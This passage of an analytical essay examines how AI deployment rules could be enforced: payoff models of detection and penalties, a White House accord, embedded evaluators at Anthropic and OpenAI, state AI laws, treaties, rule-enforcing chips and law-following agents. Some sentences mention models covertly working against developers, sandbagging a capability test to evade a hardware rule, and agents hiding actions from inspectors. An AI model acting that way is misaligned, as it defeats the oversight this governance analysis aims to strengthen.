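| Seabed mining | A few companies with a government's backing | Yes, well beforehand | Possibly billions of dollars | No known commercial mining, US permit pending |
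| Early genetic engineering | Many laboratories | Sometimes, through colleagues | A few months' lead | Mostly obeyed, then relaxed |
| Gene drives | A small number of laboratories | Perhaps only after it spreads | Fewer deaths from malaria, fame | Untested |
| Solar geoengineering | Almost anyone on a small scale, some states on a large one | Only on a large scale | Publicity and small sales so far | Researchers held back, a start-up did not |
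| Internal use of advanced AI | A few leading developers | Often not | Very large, and it may widen the developer's lead | See the companies' mixed record |

Whether a rule lasts seems to depend more on how much a party gains by abandoning it than on how many parties it binds. The Quebec clause bound only two governments and still failed, while many laboratories kept to the genetic engineering limits. Those limits delayed researchers by months, whereas abandoning the Quebec clause freed the United States from a veto over its most powerful weapon, and a mining company that left the international system avoided further delays there.

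Visibility helps only if somebody can act on what they see. The Metals Company announces each step towards an American permit in a press release, but the International Seabed Authority still can't stop it. NIH found out late about breaches of its genetic engineering rules, but it could act on them because it controlled the money that the researchers needed. Breaking a rule on AI brings a large gain and is hard to detect, so AI rules will probably be harder to keep than those for genetic engineering. Unlike AI, none of the other technologies could help design its own successor, so breaking a rule early did not give anyone a lead that grew by itself.

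These comparisons are suggestive at most. People remember these four cases because someone wrote the rules down and later argued about them. The sample may leave out rules that quietly prevented a technology from ever being used, and promises that everyone forgot. Cause and effect may also be reversed, since people agree most easily on rules that will be easy to obey.

The sample is also very small. If each of the three features in the comparison could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations, and four cases could cover at most half of them. If the rules had succeeded in two of the four cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. It is also unclear how to count the Quebec clause, which both governments followed and one then discarded.

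Other cases could give a more hopeful picture. Franck and colleagues noted that the United States had large stocks of poison gas and had not used them in the Second World War. Germany and Britain, which had both joined the 1925 treaty against chemical weapons, did not gas each other's troops or cities either. But the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it, which it did only in 1975, so fear of retaliation may explain the restraint better than the rule does.

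## How could a rule be made to hold?

If fear of retaliation kept Britain and Germany from gassing each other's cities, each must have expected to lose more than it would gain by breaking the rule. People need a similar reason to expect AI developers to keep their promises. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining between future AI systems, defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' beliefs about one's future behaviour match one's real intentions. A developer that intends to keep its word may still be unable to show this, and a rival that doubts it will hurry anyway.

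### Detection and penalties

Suppose two rival developers have agreed to the same deployment rule. The table gives one developer's payoff, and its rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival keeps the rule | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps the rule | 3 | 1 |
| Developer breaks the rule | 4 | 2 |

A developer gets 1 more by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. Both therefore break it and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it.

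A penalty can change this. If a breach comes to light with probability d and then costs the developer P, keeping the rule pays better when

d × P > 1.

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the penalty must be above 2. With a 25 per cent chance it must be above 4, which is more than a lone rule-breaker earns in total.

Inspectors can also wrongly accuse a developer that keeps the rule. If such a developer has a 10 per cent chance of being punished, keeping the rule protects it less, and the penalty needed at 50 per cent detection rises from 2 to 2.5. The gain from breaking the rule matters more. If it were 10 instead of 1, every penalty would have to be ten times as large. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so even the largest possible fine may not deter one that expects a decisive lead from using its system early. In that case, someone would have to stop the breach before it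 happened.

Publicity and outside evaluators mainly make breaches more likely to be detected. Laws and treaties can add penalties, and technical measures might make some breaches impossible. Most of the stronger measures do not exist yet.

| Means | In place by November 2026 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Company frameworks, the White House accord | Common standards for the industry |
| Evaluators inside companies | METR at Anthropic, short pilots at OpenAI | Employee-level access required by law |
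| Law | EU and Californian statutes, New York's from January 2027 | Waiting periods, power to block models |
| Treaties | None that provides for AI inspections | Limits on computing power, with inspectors |
| Chips | Encryption that protects models while they run | Tamper-proof chips that enforce rules |
| Law-following AI | Models trained to refuse some illegal requests | Agents whose obedience a rival can check |

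### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should do four things:

- Monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
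- Have an internal team check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
- Have an independent committee of the board oversee this work and receive the auditors' reports.

The accord covers training, so it applies even to systems the public never sees. But it creates no legal duty and no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In the example, P is therefore whatever a company loses in customers, staff and goodwill when people learn that it broke its word. They may not learn of it, because the auditors report to the company's own board. The accord also names no capability or event at which a company must stop, so a company could carry out all four undertakings and still deploy a dangerous system.

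The accord acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards could matter more than the accord, because it is hard to embarrass a company over a promise so vague that no one can tell whether it was broken.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers usually see a model for a short time and in artificial conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure such results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators who work inside a company can also read its records, talk to its staff and see how it uses its models day to day.

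After Amodei and Altman promised such access in September, their companies negotiated over what the evaluators could publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, although Amodei had promised evaluators the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators already known to it controlled their own conclusions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

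The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. METR may publish without approval. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

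These terms come close to what Amodei promised, but so far they apply only to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. In the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks, but a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and cannot send them away.

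METR's heavily redacted November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is not a fair test of the new terms, because work on it began in August. The next report will show whether the narrower terms let the public see more.

Reviewers have disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company relied on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions.

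Making evaluators financially independent is harder. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic pays directly and already ran a joint business group with. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. METR is more independent because it has raised about $71 million in commitments and does not depend on one customer's fee.

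**OpenAI.** On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice (four months) | OpenAI chooses which staff it may talk to freely |
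| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run, with a wider review of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests (six weeks) | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is less than Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the founder of a safety research group points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

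Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors too. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but three former OpenAI safety researchers, dismissed in October, also think the company has gone back on Altman's promise. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If staff believe that account, they will tell even a well-placed evaluator less.

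The assessors did win useful rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that its team of six can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The team may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

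ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge. A weak joint promise can do harm by giving a company an easier standard to say it has met.

The largest gap for a deployment rule is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. They could find that a model is dangerous, but their work would not show that OpenAI had violated the framework.

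Even with good access, evaluators need time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that shorter reviews can cover several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report. As far as is publicly known, Google and Meta have not given any outside evaluator terms like METR's at Anthropic.

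### What the law requires

A law can turn a voluntary promise into a duty, as the European Union, California and New York have each done to different degrees.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine | Binds a company to its own published rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only indirectly, through a voluntary code |
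| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model at release, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes |

The EU's duties apply to general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which may be well before release. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, a far stronger penalty than a fine. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to write a safety framework and follow it, but signing is voluntary and Meta declined.

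California's law goes further towards making companies keep their rules. A large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if it doesn't. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the law doesn't say what a company has to promise in its framework, and the company can loosen the framework at any time as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

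New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that ban when they brought the text closer to California's, and cut the highest fine from $30 million to $3 million.

These fines are small compared with what a company could gain by breaking a rule. If the chance of detection is 50 per cent, a fine of $1 million deters only breaches worth less than $500,000, and six weeks' lead on a new model is worth far more than that. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of up to $1.5 billion, which at the same chance of detection would deter breaches worth up to $750 million.

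A federal order on reviewing models before release became weaker in a similar way. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft executive order gave the government 90 days to review powerful models. Trump delayed signing after industry objected, and the version he signed in June allowed 30 days. A president acting alone can also cancel an executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI testing.

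### California's suit against OpenAI

Older laws can also apply to broken promises. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, and says the break-in was one of 80 known incidents. The state argues that OpenAI's public safety promises were deceptive, and asks a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any resulting profits (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

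The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if each of the 80 incidents were one violation, and $2.5 billion if each of a million misled users were one. An order to change the company's practices could therefore matter more than the money.

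If the state wins, companies will take on more risk by breaking a published safety rule, but also by publishing one. A cautious lawyer might then advise other companies to promise less. California limits that reaction by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, but only a minimum standard for the framework's content would prevent it.

OpenAI also made legally significant promises when it converted to a more conventional company in 2025, because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the plan. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that these commitments cover exactly the sort of decisions that preceded the break-in, such as how to test and supervise an unreleased model. It says safety is the one area in which the nonprofit kept full control. The attorneys general used their bargaining power to get promises about systems that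 did not yet exist. Regulators could ask for deployment rules in the same way when a company seeks permission for a merger or a new data centre.

### Promises that depend on a rival

Competitors can also enforce a rule on one another if each promises to keep it only as long as the others do. Suppose the two developers in the example face the same choice every quarter. Each keeps the rule until it sees the other break it, and from then on breaks it too. A developer that cheats gets 4 a quarter until its rival notices and 2 a quarter afterwards, whereas one that keeps the rule gets 3 throughout.

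Let δ be the value of a payoff next quarter compared with the same payoff now. It is below 1 partly because the race may end before then. If the rival takes k quarters to notice a breach, keeping the rule pays better when

δᵏ > 1/2.

With δ at 0.9, the promises hold even if detection takes six quarters. If each developer thinks the race has a 30 per cent chance of ending in any given quarter, δ is at most 0.7, and the promises hold only if rivals notice cheating within one quarter. Conditional promises are therefore most likely to fail near the end of a race, when the developers need them most. They fail even sooner if cheating raises a developer's chance of winning outright.

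Such promises would last longer if violations could be detected quickly and reliably, or if the promises covered something rivals can easily observe, such as public release instead of internal use.

### Treaties and inspection

States can also promise one another to keep a rule, but no court can easily force a powerful state to comply. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. Inspections can reveal a breach, but only while a state lets the inspectors in. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections of each other's nuclear forces a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

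No treaty provides for AI inspections. Proposals for them mostly start with computing power, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Few companies can make those chips. Inspectors could count the chips, compare a site's electricity use with its declared work, and check the records of large training runs. They would find it harder to tell what a finished model was doing, since the same chips can run it for customers or for research on the next model.

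Several detection methods can together catch most cheating, even if each would miss most of it alone. If chip records, site visits and staff reports each had an independent 25 per cent chance of revealing a breach, together they would have a 58 per cent chance. The penalty needed in the example would then fall from 4 to about 1.7.

Staff reports may be the most useful of the three for internal deployment, because employees see how a company actually uses its systems. California's law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes stronger channels for an AGI project run by the US government. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause themselves. Dissenters could stay anonymous by acting through a representative, and someone would have to resolve each complaint, not just file it. A board of technical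 experts, with legal authority from Congress, would approve or refuse new training runs.

Hastings-Woodhouse also points to CRITIC, the system American agencies use for urgent warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed would help in an AI emergency, but only if the president wanted to hear the warning. A state-run project would have no outside regulator, and the government that wanted an exception to the rule would also be the one setting it.

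### Chips that enforce a rule

States hesitate to let inspectors see their most valuable secrets. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose using hardware to do the checking. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, and everything going into or out of the chip would pass through that processor. It could sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute" without revealing the model or the exact figure. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its signing keys and could also destroy the chip.

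The same processor could enforce rules. It might pause a large training run until the model had passed a set of tests, or let a model run only on approved chips with its safeguards in place. The chip's owner or a group of states could set these rules. If the owner of a data centre locked in a rule for a year and had no key to change it, a rival would need to trust only the lock, not the owner's intentions.

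Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that every party can look for hidden weaknesses. They would also make the chips stop working unless they are updated regularly, for example every three months. Governments could use these updates to replace a rule that was written too early and has become outdated. But the rule would then hold only as long as the people who control the updates keep it in place.

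Part of the technology exists. Some AI chips can already encrypt models and data while processing them and prove to a user what software they are running. As of April 2025, however, this did not work when many chips ran one job together, as large training runs require. Nobody has built a version that could resist a determined state. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

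The chips would also take years to spread. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip carried the device from now on, older chips would still provide an eighth of the total after three years, which might be enough for a secret project.

Hardware is better suited to enforcing rules on compute, location and elapsed time than rules on capability or intent, because a chip can count operations reliably but can't reliably measure how dangerous a model is. For example, a rule that stops training when a model scores too high on a test fails if the developer trains the model to do badly on it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that checking for this without exposing the developer's secrets is very difficult.

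### AI agents that obey the law

Whether a promise made before AGI is kept may depend on AI systems built afterwards. Suppose two companies, X and Y, consider agreeing to share their future profits and take the same safety measures, so that neither has to race. After signing, Y could build an AI agent to raise the value of its shares. That agent could set up another agent that earns money secretly and sends cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble claiming its share even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the court that hears the case. If X foresees these problems, it won't sign the agreement.

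Some lawyers and AI researchers therefore propose law-following AI, agents that refuse to break the law even when doing so would help their owners. X and Y would agree to use only such agents and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral third party, sworn to secrecy, would inspect the agents while X and Y were building them. Neither company could use an AI lawyer against the other unless both had the same one. States could make similar agreements, since they too act only through people and systems that carry out their orders.

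Developers already train models to refuse some illegal requests, but an inspector would have to be sure that an agent would keep refusing. Scientists can't yet fully predict the behaviour of a worm with 302 neurons, let alone a large neural network. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* adds that an agent could secretly arrange something in the world before an honest inspection and still pass. A developer could also show the inspector one agent and use another.

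Relying on agents to follow the law is also difficult because laws vary between countries, courts change how they interpret them, and most people think breaking an unjust law is sometimes right. Law-following agents would do little to reassure a rival state if their government could rewrite the law, unless their instructions put a treaty above national law.

### When a commitment is too strong

A rule that nobody can break may also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window forces the other to swerve, but if both do it, they crash. The Soviet Union is thought to have built a nuclear control system that could launch on sensor readings alone.

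States could build something similar for AI. Suppose two states each commit to an automatic cyberattack on any data centre that appears to break a treaty. If the sensors gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of months, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in five years would be 45 per cent. Automatic responses are much safer when they are mild and easy to undo, such as pausing a shipment of chips, and a person decides on anything more severe.

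Methods that make promises credible also make threats credible. In a negotiation over a prize of 100, a state that can bind itself to refuse anything less than 90 may well get 90. If both sides do this, no agreement is possible, even though almost any division would be better for both than a war. Drafters could design a commitment device that accepts only limits on its owner's use of AI, but such limits are hard to separate from threats. For example, a promise to stop enforcing a limit once a rival breaks it is partly a threat.

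Strong enforcement also gives power to whoever controls it. If every advanced chip needed an update to keep working, the body that issued the updates could shut down any country's AI, including its hospitals' systems, within three months. Requiring several states to approve each change would make abuse harder, but those states could still use this power against everyone else. Petrie and colleagues consider letting chips run some kinds of work whatever the rule-setters decide later. Small-scale and medical uses would be good candidates, because they pose less danger and losing them would harm people most.

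Time limits reduce both dangers but make the rule easier to leave. An agreement that the parties renewed every six months, with a 10 per cent chance of collapse at each renewal, would have only a 39 per cent chance of lasting five years. A five-year lock would avoid that risk, but nobody could repair a mistake in the rule until the lock expired. A shorter lock is safer while people are still learning whether a rule works, as long as the parties cannot all leave on the day a new system is ready. Staggering the expiry dates would help, because a state that wanted to deploy would still have some of its chips locked.
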